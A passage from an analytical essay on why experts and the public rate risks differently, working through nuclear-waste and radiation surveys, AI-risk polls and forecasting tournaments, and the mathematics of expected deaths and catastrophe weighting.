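- Practitioners should give lower ratings than laypeople to every dreaded hazard that kills few people, including those outside their own field.
- Practitioners should give higher ratings than laypeople to undramatic hazards that kill many people.

Each prediction is useful because it could fail. But people who know more about death rates would probably also rate undramatic causes of death higher, even if they defined risk the same way as everyone else. A reversal of the gap for these hazards is therefore weaker support for the wording explanation than a gap that closes when the question specifies a quantity.

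### Questions that name a quantity

In the 1979 data, the disagreement over nuclear power reversed when the researchers asked about annual deaths, but the original disagreement returned when they asked about deaths in a disastrous year. Whether naming a quantity closes the gap can therefore depend on the quantity named. However, these comparisons were between laypeople's answers and published estimates, and practitioners might have given other figures.

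A Swedish survey about nuclear waste compared 137 practitioners, all experts, with 1,099 members of the public. Few of the experts put the risk above "very small", while 65 percent of the public did. The groups disagreed as sharply about whether the country had solved the problem of storing the waste. Sjöberg reports that most of the experts were satisfied with the current solution, but very few members of the public were.

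The question about storage didn't ask anyone to rate a risk, so different definitions of "risk" can't directly explain the split. This is good evidence that the groups disagreed about more than the meaning of that word. But people can interpret "solved" differently too. An engineer may call the problem solved once a safe design exists, while a resident may think it unsolved until some community has agreed to take the waste.

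That agreement was hard to get. In 1995, Storuman, a northern Swedish community of about 7,000 people, held a referendum on whether the nuclear industry's waste company could keep looking for a repository site there, and 70.5 percent voted no. Drottz-Sjöberg then interviewed people on both sides. Opponents often talked about tradition, personal control, future generations and preserving the wilderness, and supporters about jobs and investment. People who agreed about the chance of a leak could still have voted differently.

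*Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste* (Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, 1997) reports answers to two questions that were more exact, apparently from the same survey of experts. Respondents estimated for how many years waste could injure people, and how many metres down it should lie if Sweden stored it in bedrock. They answered separately for low-, medium- and high-level waste (the last is mostly used nuclear fuel).

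The experts thought high-level waste would stay dangerous for about 20,000 years. The article gives the public's estimate as 2,000 years and local politicians' as 500, but elsewhere it describes the politicians' estimates as longer than the public's, so these two figures may be swapped. Either way, the experts' estimate was at least ten times as long as the public's. But the public wanted the repository to be deeper than the experts did, and deeper than the roughly 500 metres in Swedish plans.

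Asking about a specific quantity therefore reversed the gap in one case and only narrowed it in the other. The experts who called the risk very small still thought the waste was dangerous, but they seem to have expected rock and engineering to keep this long-lasting danger away from people. A member of the public who doubted this would reasonably want more rock and rate the risk higher, even while defining risk the same way. This fits a disagreement about whether the repository will work.

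The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody can convert years of danger or repository depth into a number of deaths. The experts also knew the official plans and may simply have given a depth close to the planned one. People may want a deeper repository because they think a leak is likely, or because they think even an unlikely leak would be intolerable. Among the public and the politicians, the overall rating of nuclear-waste risk correlated only about 0.2 with the preferred depth for each type of waste, and hardly at all with how long they thought the waste would be dangerous. So both questions are poor measures of what these respondents meant by risk.

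The similar estimates that underwriters and students gave don't settle the matter either. Nobody asked the two groups for risk ratings as well, and those might also have been similar, so the exact question may not explain why the estimates agreed.

### Dreaded hazards outside the practitioner's field

The nuclear-waste experts in Sjöberg's research rated non-nuclear risks much as the public did. A general habit of judging risk by the number of deaths wouldn't explain that. According to CARISMAND's summary of the Swedish research, the experts gave low ratings to all hazards connected with nuclear technology.

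*Risk perception by industrial radiographers* (Orton, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2001) supports the same conclusion. It surveyed 45 Hungarian and 29 British radiographers, whose work put them at risk of high radiation doses. Their average rating across all the listed risks did not differ significantly from that of 1,461 British citizens. The radiographers saw most radiation risks as small, but they thought East European nuclear power plants were a large risk to them personally. Swedish and Spanish citizens also worried about those plants. Working with radiation evidently didn't lead the radiographers to dismiss every radiation hazard.

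But equal averages can hide exactly the pattern that the wording explanation predicts. Suppose a list has ten dreaded hazards that kill few people and ten ordinary ones that kill many. Practitioners who count only deaths might rate each of the dreaded hazards one point lower than the public does and each of the ordinary ones one point higher. Their average over the list would be the same as the public's:

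(10 × −1 + 10 × 1) / 20 = 0.

To rule this out, researchers have to compare the groups hazard by hazard. A fair comparison must also include other hazards that people dread as much as nuclear waste, such as accidents at chemical plants. If most of the non-nuclear items are hazards such as traffic and falls, the experts' ordinary ratings of these show little about how they would rate another potential catastrophe.

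Sjöberg describes a survey in Bordeaux in which experts on hygiene and safety rated a wide range of risks lower than the public did, but in almost the same order. This gap doesn't support the wording explanation, because experts who counted only deaths would have changed the order, moving dreaded hazards down and common causes of death up. The French experts may have used the lower part of the scale, or they may have thought that most of the hazards were under better control than the public supposed. Sjöberg doubts that anyone could be an expert on everything on the list.

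### Undramatic hazards that kill many people

Radiation provides the best comparisons here because its sources include a dreaded technology (nuclear power), a routine medical procedure (X-rays) and a gas that seeps into houses (radon). The 1979 experts rated X-rays as riskier than laypeople did, and nuclear power as less risky. Slovic (2012) writes in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts show this pattern, rating nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and radon as riskier.

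*Radiation risk perception* (2014) confirms most of this in a comparison of 332 experts who were regularly exposed to radiation with 1,020 laypeople. The experts gave significantly higher ratings to X-rays and natural radiation, and lower ones to nuclear waste and to an accident at a nuclear installation. A general tendency to play down radiation or choose low numbers therefore can't fully explain their low ratings.

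Perko, Adam and Stassen (2015), in *The differences in perception of radiological risks*, found a similar reversal in Belgium. New employees in the nuclear sector and workers exposed to radiation at work rated medical X-rays as riskier than an accident at a nuclear installation. Members of the public with no experience of radiological risks rated the accident as riskier, while those with some experience showed no significant difference. Each group rated both hazards, so a general tendency to give high or low ratings can't explain why the order differed between groups.

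Practitioners who counted expected deaths could have given these answers, because doctors X-ray large numbers of people every year and serious nuclear accidents are rare. But practitioners who meant only probability by "risk" could have given them too, because they would expect to have an X-ray far more often than to be caught in an accident. Some laypeople may also not know that X-rays can cause cancer, or may underestimate the deaths as badly as the League members did in 1979.

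Specialists and the public gave similar ratings to radon in the Swedish survey, which supported Sjöberg's rule that experts give low ratings only to the risks they manage. The rule fits the 2014 survey less well, because experts there rated natural radiation, much of which comes from radon, higher than the public did. None of those experts manages natural radiation, so under the rule the two groups' ratings should have been equal.

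The two surveys used different items, and people may find "natural radiation" less alarming than a gas in their own home. The Swedish public may also have heard more warnings about radon, which would have raised its ratings to the experts' level. So the lack of a reversal in the Swedish survey doesn't prove that its experts ignored deaths, nor does the reversal in the later survey prove that its experts counted only deaths. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how many deaths each group attributed to each hazard.

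Experts' higher ratings of alcohol and smoking are also consistent with judging risk by the number of deaths. But experts on lifestyle risks are usually different people from experts on nuclear waste, so one group may rate smoking high and another may rate nuclear waste low without anyone applying a single definition to both.

Of the three predictions, the reversal for undramatic killers has the most support, with radon in Sweden as the main exception. It is also the one that differences in knowledge explain most easily. The Swedish results on other hazards and on waste storage are harder to explain by the question's wording. The question probably contributes to practitioners' low ratings, but the nuclear-waste experts also seem to have believed that their own field was safer than the public thought.

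That belief could have several sources, any of which could lower a rating however the question was worded. Practitioners may trust the organisations that manage the hazard, and Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg note that the nuclear-waste experts trusted them much more than the public did. People who already think a technology is safe may choose to work with it. Practitioners may also get used to a danger they face every day.

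### A survey that would separate definition from belief

To find out how much of a gap comes from the meaning of "risk", researchers would have to ask both groups what they believe about each hazard as well as how they rate it. Respondents would give their estimates of the yearly probability of a disaster, the number of deaths in an average year, and the number in a disastrous year, along with an overall risk rating. Then they would say what they had counted as risk.

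These questions would let researchers distinguish the engineer at the dam from the colleague who gave the same modest rating for a different reason. Their answers about probability would show that the engineer expects 100 deaths a year and the colleague expects 0.1.

For whole groups, the researchers could work out from the ratings of many hazards how each group turns its beliefs into a rating. They could then put one group's beliefs into the other group's rule. Suppose that experts and laypeople both give a reactor disaster a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and expect no deaths otherwise. Experts think a disaster would kill 1,000 people, and laypeople think it would kill 100,000. The expected annual fatalities are 1 for the experts and 100 for the laypeople. Suppose the ratings follow these rules, in which each tenfold increase in deaths adds a fixed amount:

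- Experts: 2 + log₁₀(expected deaths)
- Laypeople: 2 + ½ log₁₀(expected deaths) + ½ log₁₀(disaster deaths)

The experts give a rating of 2 + 0 = 2, and the laypeople one of 2 + 1 + 2.5 = 5.5. If the experts kept their beliefs but adopted the lay rule, their rating would be

2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5.

The difference in definition accounts for 1.5 points of the 3.5-point gap, and the difference in belief accounts for the other 2. With other numbers, the split can depend on whether the researchers swap the definitions or the beliefs first, so they should report both results.

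The calculation depends on people's estimates, which can change a hundredfold with the format of the question, so the researchers should assign several formats at random within each group and check whether the split remains. They should also say whose risk they mean and explain "an average year", which some people would take to mean a typical year without a disaster and others a long-run average that includes disasters. The formula above uses the typical year because it counts the disaster separately. Experts should answer before they confer. Sjöberg cites a study in which teams of experts estimated the probability of failures in a nuclear power plant. Their first estimates differed by as much as a factor of 50 and converged only after the teams had seen one another's work.

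People's definitions of risk are hard to measure. Drottz-Sjöberg compared a single scale of definitions with four separate ones and found that the single scale could hide a great variety of views, especially among people who chose the middle option. On a scale from probability to consequences, someone might choose the middle because they multiply the two, because they use each at different times, or because they have never thought about it. Respondents should therefore describe what they counted in their own words, after giving their ratings, so that they don't take a definition from the question. Researchers could then compare what people say they count with the factors that their ratings follow.

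People may also adjust their beliefs to suit their feelings. Someone who dislikes nuclear power might rate its risk as high and then give a high probability of disaster to match. The calculation would count this as a difference of belief, even though the dislike came first. To check for this, researchers could give a random half of each group a stated probability and death toll, much as Ebert and Durbach did with the death rates of skiers. If the gap between the groups stayed the same in that half, false beliefs about the numbers would be an unlikely cause, provided people accepted and remembered the figures. Neither is certain. In the repeat of the lethality experiment, Fischhoff and MacGregor told people the correct answers, but about an hour later the participants recalled a given figure correctly only one time in six.

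The choice of hazards and people matters as much as the questions. A survey testing nuclear waste practitioners should cover nuclear waste itself, equally dreaded hazards from other industries, and undramatic causes of death for which nobody in the nuclear industry is responsible. The sample should include professional risk assessors as well as practitioners, because the 1979 claim was about risk assessors. Rowe and Wright offer a template for documenting such studies because earlier ones confounded expertise with age, sex and education.

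Four studies have each carried out part of this design, but none put the full set of questions to both practitioners and laypeople. The 1979 survey collected risk ratings from experts and laypeople, and laypeople's estimates of deaths in average and disastrous years. It did not ask for the probability of a disaster or the respondents' own definitions of risk. Sjöberg's study of 43 risks asked for probability, consequences and an overall rating, but did not compare practitioners with the public. Marris and colleagues had people in Norfolk rate risks under five definitions, but surveyed only laypeople. Drottz-Sjöberg (2004), in *From risk analysis to the safety case*, interviewed specialists who assess or regulate nuclear-waste storage in Sweden and Finland about how they define risk and safety.

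## What surveys about AI risk measure

Researchers who compare experts and the public on AI can't check the answers against annual deaths, as the psychologists did in 1979, because most of the harms people fear from AI haven't happened. Instead, they have asked about personal risk, excitement, agreement with statements about catastrophe, and the probability of defined disasters. They have also recruited very different experts, from academics who develop AI to people who study the harm it might do. The experts appear less worried than the public in some of these surveys and more worried in others.

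### Ratings of personal risk

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the psychometric method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each of 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rated a random 15 statements on six-point scales. The risk question was "How do you assess the risk of this development for yourself personally", with answers from "low risk" to "high risk". Respondents also rated how likely each development was, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall.

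On a scale converted to run from −100% to +100%, the experts' average risk rating was 19.3% and the public's was 34.7%. One step on the original scale is worth 40 percentage points, so the groups were

(34.7 − 19.3) / 40 ≈ 0.4

of a step apart.

Respondents rated the risk to themselves, which can differ from person to person. AI may threaten a cashier's livelihood and improve a computer scientist's. If so, their ratings would differ even if they agreed about every fact and meant the same thing by "risk". Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, which would have avoided this problem, but dropped those answers because they correlated very strongly with the answers about personal risk. Despite the correlation, the gap between experts and laypeople could have been a different size for risk to society.

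The question also doesn't specify whether respondents should rate a development as if it were certain to happen or take its likelihood into account. The averages for six of the statements show why this matters.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0% | −19.8% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
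| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2% | 18.1% | 43.9% | 57.2% |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9% | 17.6% | 15.7% | 49.0% |
| independently drives automobiles | 60.2% | 68.9% | −11.1% | 36.1% |
| knows everything about me | 34.6% | 43.8% | 74.4% | 60.8% |
| divides society | 43.8% | 42.4% | 58.3% | 46.7% |

The experts thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, yet they rated the personal risk above the middle of the scale. Respondents who imagined that it had happened would presumably choose the highest risk rating, and those who thought mainly of how improbable it was would choose the lowest. If 65 percent of experts did the first and 35 percent the second, their average would be

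0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × (−100) = 30,

which is almost exactly what Brauner and colleagues found. The public's average would need a split of 71 to 29. The difference between the groups' risk ratings for this statement could therefore come entirely from how a few more people read the question.

The likelihood ratings are easier to interpret because respondents were asked to rate a specific quantity. The public thought the destruction of humanity was much more likely than the experts did, which is a difference of belief. The gap was 56 points for likelihood and only 12 for risk, so naming a quantity made the gap wider. If the wording explained practitioners' low ratings, the gap should have narrowed.

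Only about 25 experts rated each statement (119 × 15/71), so small differences between these averages could be chance, but a gap of 56 points is too large for that. Careless answers from the public probably contributed to it. The public rated the destruction of humanity −43.4% on the scale from negative to positive, and the experts rated it −80.8%. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative about such threats, but these averages show the reverse. Some of the public probably answered without much thought, since it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans would mind the end of humanity less than computer scientists would. Random answers average 0, so they pull a group's average towards the middle. But for random answers alone to raise the average likelihood rating from the experts' −76% to the public's −19.8%, 74 percent of the public would have had to answer that question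 at random, with everyone else answering as the experts did.

Across all 71 statements, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25.2% against 12.7%) but less risky. So their lower risk ratings overall can't be explained by doubt that the developments will happen. If both groups treated risk as likelihood combined with harm, the experts must have expected a typical development to do considerably less harm, at least to themselves, than the public expected.

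Besides expertise, the samples also differed in gender, age and language. About 78 percent of the experts were men, compared with 48 percent of the public. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the two groups didn't answer identically worded questions. Of the 119 experts, 62 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, the two options below "expert".

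### How much risk counts in an overall judgment

Brauner and colleagues also conclude that the experts give risk less weight. They fitted a formula for each group that predicts a person's overall judgment of AI from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit. With 100% written as 1, the formulas are

- Experts: −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

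The same rise in perceived risk goes with a fall in overall judgment that is almost twice as large for the public as for experts. The groups therefore differ in how much risk counts against a technology, but this doesn't show that they mean different things by "risk".

It also doesn't explain why the experts liked AI better. The experts' average overall judgment was −0.04 and the public's was −0.20. If we put the experts' average ratings (0.193 for risk and 0.153 for benefit) into the public's formula, the result is

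−0.036 − 0.361 × 0.193 + 0.703 × 0.153 ≈ 0.00,

so the experts would have judged AI slightly more favourably with the public's weights than with their own. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives −0.20, the same as before. The whole gap in overall judgment comes from the ratings of risk and benefit.

In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, but the correlation was stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). The affect heuristic would produce this pattern if laypeople relied more on a general feeling about AI when they answered both questions. Brauner and colleagues accept that such brief scenarios mostly capture feelings rather than careful thought about outcomes.

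### Excitement and concern

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a well-known comparison from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, is based on 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Respondents said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, but they weren't asked for an overall risk rating. Among the experts, 47 percent were more excited and 15 percent more concerned, compared with 11 and 51 percent of the public. When Pew asked the public again in June 2026, the figures were 9 and 52 percent (Pew Research Center, 2026).

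The question measures only whether people's excitement or concern is stronger, without specifying what either feeling is about. Two people who both think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could give opposite answers if one expects it to cure cancer and the other expects little benefit from it. The phrase "in daily life" also directs attention to chatbots and office software rather than rare disasters. The survey's question about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years also requires respondents to weigh benefits against harms. On that question, 56 percent of experts and 17 percent of the public expected a positive impact.

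Questions about particular worries are more informative. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, 56 percent of the public but only 25 percent of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, and 57 percent of the public but 37 percent of the experts were highly concerned about loss of human connection. But similar shares of both groups were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information (66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts) and about biased decisions (55 percent of each). If the experts had simply worried less or avoided strong answers, they would have been less concerned about these too.

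The groups also held different beliefs about jobs. 64 percent of the public and 39 percent of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, although experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 percent, compared with 33 percent of the public). The 25-point gap in expectations about jobs overall is smaller than the 31-point gap in concern. The rest of the gap in concern may reflect who stands to lose, since 76 percent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public, and both groups could be right about their own prospects.

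Job loss was also the most common fear when Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. It worried 64 percent of them, ahead of becoming mentally dependent on AI (56 percent). These figures show how many people have each fear, but not how likely they think the harm is. A person could fear losing a job more than human extinction simply because job loss seems far more likely.

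### Whether catastrophic risks are overstated

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with statements directly about catastrophe, but did not ask them for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement with the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" averaged 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

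Agreement depends on whose claims a respondent has in mind. Field mentions one researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent and another who thinks it effectively zero. Someone whose own estimate is 5 percent could reasonably call the risk overstated when thinking of the first and understated when thinking of the second. And the word "overstated" doesn't mean "small". In the whole sample, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least

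43 + 77 − 100 = 20 percent

agreed with both.

Other statements show clearer differences of belief. Safety researchers strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, with an average of 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. Someone who thinks a dangerous system is easy to turn off has good reason to expect fewer disasters, whatever they count as risk. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about safety research. He suggests that better explanations of its basic concepts would help, although people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

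The sample is too small to show much about safety researchers as a group. Their published average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, and only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part.

### The probability of a defined catastrophe

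Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) defined catastrophic harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey, run in late 2025, used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

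The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

This definition is much more precise than "risk", but it still combines very different harms. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths gives

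$100 billion / 1 million = $100,000 per death.

In 1994, British Rail usually valued preventing a single death at about £700,000, several times as much. Financial losses can therefore qualify an outcome as a catastrophe even if a safety agency would consider them far less serious than a million deaths. One expert might be thinking of a cyberattack that ruins banks but kills nobody, and another of an engineered plague, and both would put their points in the same category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm.

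The answer format may have raised the probabilities. An expert with no idea what to expect could divide the 100 points evenly among the five levels, which would give catastrophe 20 percent, close to the panel's highest figure. The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise. If nine experts say 2 percent and a tenth says 90 percent, the average is

(9 × 2 + 90) / 10 = 10.8 percent,

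although nine of the ten think a catastrophe very unlikely.

It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, because they didn't ask for the overall probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A conflict between major powers, for example, could cause several of them.

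The panelists work on the harms of AI, and some had put themselves forward. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than other AI experts. They did not survey the public, so their results can't show a gap between experts and laypeople. The results do show how much the definition of a catastrophe matters. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of one by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count.

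### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The best-known of those tournaments ran from June to October 2022, so its results reflect opinion just before the release of ChatGPT. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular dangers to humanity, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants estimated the probability of various disasters, exchanged arguments, and could win money for persuading others. The institute separately surveyed 912 college graduates.

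The median estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were

- Experts on AI risk: 3 percent
- College graduates: 2 percent
- Superforecasters: 0.38 percent

Different definitions of "risk" can hardly explain these differences, because respondents were asked for the probability of a named event by a set date. They could still disagree about whether AI counts as the cause, for instance if terrorists used it to design a virus. But the differences are mostly differences of belief, and the experts were more alarmed than the laypeople.

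They were not typical AI researchers. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work to prevent human extinction. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and that people who stay in such a tournament may be unusually open to unconventional ideas.

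The college graduates' figure depended almost entirely on the format. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first gave respondents ten examples of probabilities, many of them very low. These included a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which makes it a third as likely as a random newborn's becoming president. The first estimate was higher by a factor of

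0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of about eight. People answering in percentages rarely go below 1 percent, and those who have just read examples about lightning and presidents have very small probabilities in mind. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Neither of the public's estimates, 2 percent and 1 in 30 million, is a good measure of a settled belief.

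The institute didn't repeat the experiment with the experts or superforecasters. A staff member suggested in a comment that the format probably affected them less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If odds and examples lowered the experts' answers by a factor of ten, their median would be 0.3 percent, below the superforecasters' figure.

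Discussion did little to bring the groups together, and few participants changed their minds. Yet the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 forecasts about the nearer future, so their disagreement about extinction doesn't seem to come from different expectations for the next few years. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's 2023 follow-up project, which brought together 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 people concerned about AI to find out what drives the disagreement.

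The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 short-range questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the advances that occurred, and the experts 24.6 percent. These results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction merely because they have a better record. But the experts could be better at predicting how fast AI improves without being better at predicting whether it will kill everyone.

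### Staff at an AI company

Staff at leading AI developers are the closest equivalent to the nuclear engineers in earlier surveys. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the US public. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, surveyed in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

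The study's key findings are about capabilities, productivity, jobs and unemployment. None covers catastrophic risk, so they can't show whether the staff consider their own technology safer than the public does.

Sacher and colleagues' survey offers a good example of how to separate people's beliefs from the way they reason about them. Among both the AI company's staff and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link between the two expectations was very similar in the two groups. The respondents seem to share a rough theory of how automation affects employment but to disagree about how much automation is coming. If the staff expect more automation than the public, they should therefore also expect more unemployment, unless they have some other reason to expect less. In the Pew survey, by contrast, the experts expected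 fewer job losses than the public did. Practitioners at a leading AI company may thus be more pessimistic about employment than the average conference author, because they expect AI to improve faster.

### Definition, belief and the choice of expert

Different definitions could explain part of the gap between experts and laypeople when a question uses "risk", "concerned" or "overstated" without defining it. Brauner and colleagues' risk ratings and the main Pew question are examples. Neither shows that experts and laypeople define risk differently, because nobody asked the respondents what they had counted or how many deaths they expected. The differences over jobs, future capabilities, the likelihood of particular developments and the probability of extinction are mostly differences of belief, although the odds experiment makes the size of the difference over extinction very uncertain.

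The choice of experts can reverse a result even when the question stays the same. The average response in Field's whole sample to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, just on the side of agreement. If he had surveyed equal numbers of academics and safety researchers with the same views, the average would have been

(3.27 + 1.57) / 2 = 2.42,

and "AI experts" would have disagreed. Sjöberg's distinction between experts who promote a technology and experts who warn about a hazard fits this split well.

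The same expert can also appear less worried than the public on one survey question and more worried on another. An AI researcher might see almost no chance that AI will destroy humanity within ten years, but a 3 percent chance that it will do so by 2100, and expect a good career and better medicine in the meantime. She would rate the ten-year scenario as much less likely than the German public did, and tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned. In the 2022 tournament, her 3 percent estimate would have made her appear more worried than the median college graduate.

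## Which definition of risk suits an improbable catastrophe

If an AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, the size of that risk still depends on how we define risk. It is zero if we count recorded deaths, but larger than the risk from all the world's road traffic if we count expected deaths.

Everyday usage doesn't settle which measure is right. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) points out that people use "risk" for an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking) and its probability (a smoker's risk is 10 percent). Risk analysts have added a fourth meaning, the expected amount of harm.

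### Recorded and expected deaths

The simplest measure of a hazard is its record:

recorded deaths / years of record.

The great advantage of defining risk as a death rate is that anyone can check it. Terje Aven, a professor of risk science, uses flying as an example in a University of Stavanger podcast. Commercial airlines have recently had about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights, and he thinks this rate is strong evidence that flying is safe because it is based on so much data.

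A record works badly for hazard B, the dam with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of bursting and killing 100,000 people. The probability that it survives 50 years is

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and its record would then show no deaths at all. If it burst once in that time, the record would show 2,000 deaths a year. The long-run average is 100, which no 50-year record of this dam could show. Human extinction is the extreme case, because its recorded toll stays at zero for as long as anyone is alive to read the record.

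Expected annual fatalities avoid this problem:

Σ pᵢ × Nᵢ,

where pᵢ is the yearly probability of event i and Nᵢ is the number of people it would kill. The dam scores 100 before it has killed anyone. Expected deaths can also be added together. In one of Hansson's examples, an operation has a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 percent chance of one that kills one person, which makes 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths. A government that minimises the total saves the most lives on average, and that is the best argument for the measure. Engineers often go a step further and express all the damage in money, so that the risk comes out in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. They can then add lost buildings to lost lives, but only after putting a price on a life.

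Hansson notes that researchers on risk perception usually treat expected harm as the "objective" risk and compare people's "subjective" ratings with it. He objects that multiplying deaths by their probability is a moral choice, because someone could reasonably think that one of two hazards with the same expected deaths is worse. He quotes a 1985 calculation in which the worst reactor meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people. Because its probability was 1 in 100 million per reactor each year, it made up only about 2 percent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. One of the myths in his *Seven Myths of Risk* (2005) is that such averages determine how serious a risk is.

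Hansson's other objection is that counting expected deaths leaves out the relations between people. It matters whether someone who hopes to make a fortune endangers themselves or a neighbour, even if the expected harm is the same. He accepts that the risk may be the same size in both cases, but not that it is equally acceptable.

In its glossary, the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) describes expected consequences as informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". A country with thousands of small, independent hazards will have a yearly death toll close to the expected one, but a single dam above a city will never kill the expected 100 people in a year.

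### Extra weight for large disasters

One way to distinguish the dam from scattered accidents is to raise each death toll to a power:

Σ pᵢ × Nᵢ^α.

With α = 1.2, as calculated earlier, the dam scores 1,000 and hazard A, which kills 100 people a year one at a time, scores 100. With α = 0.8, the dam scores

100,000^0.8 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,

while A still scores 100. A fairly small change in the exponent therefore turns the dam from ten times as bad as A into ten times less bad.

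The best argument for an exponent above 1 is that many deaths at once can harm a society more than the same number spread out. A burst dam may also destroy the hospitals, the local government and whole families who would have looked after one another. But the extra weight can lead a government to accept more deaths overall. With α = 1.2, it would accept 999 scattered deaths a year to get rid of the dam, although the dam kills only 100 people a year on average. There is also no agreed way to choose α, and most of the choice studies described earlier pointed to a value below 1.

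The score also depends on what counts as one event. With α = 1.2, a pandemic that kills 100,000 people has a weight of 1,000,000. If we treat the same pandemic as 100 local outbreaks that each kill 1,000 people, the weight is only

100 × 1,000^1.2 ≈ 398,000.

Avoiding large disasters can conflict with sharing risk fairly, as Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). By fairness, or equity, he meant a preference for making people's chances of dying more equal. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example with two people, whose chances of dying are 1/2 and 1/4. If the risks are independent, both people die with probability 1/8. Now suppose a policy equalises the risks at 3/8 each and they remain independent. The expected number of deaths is still 0.75, but the probability that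 both die rises to

3/8 × 3/8 ≈ 0.141.

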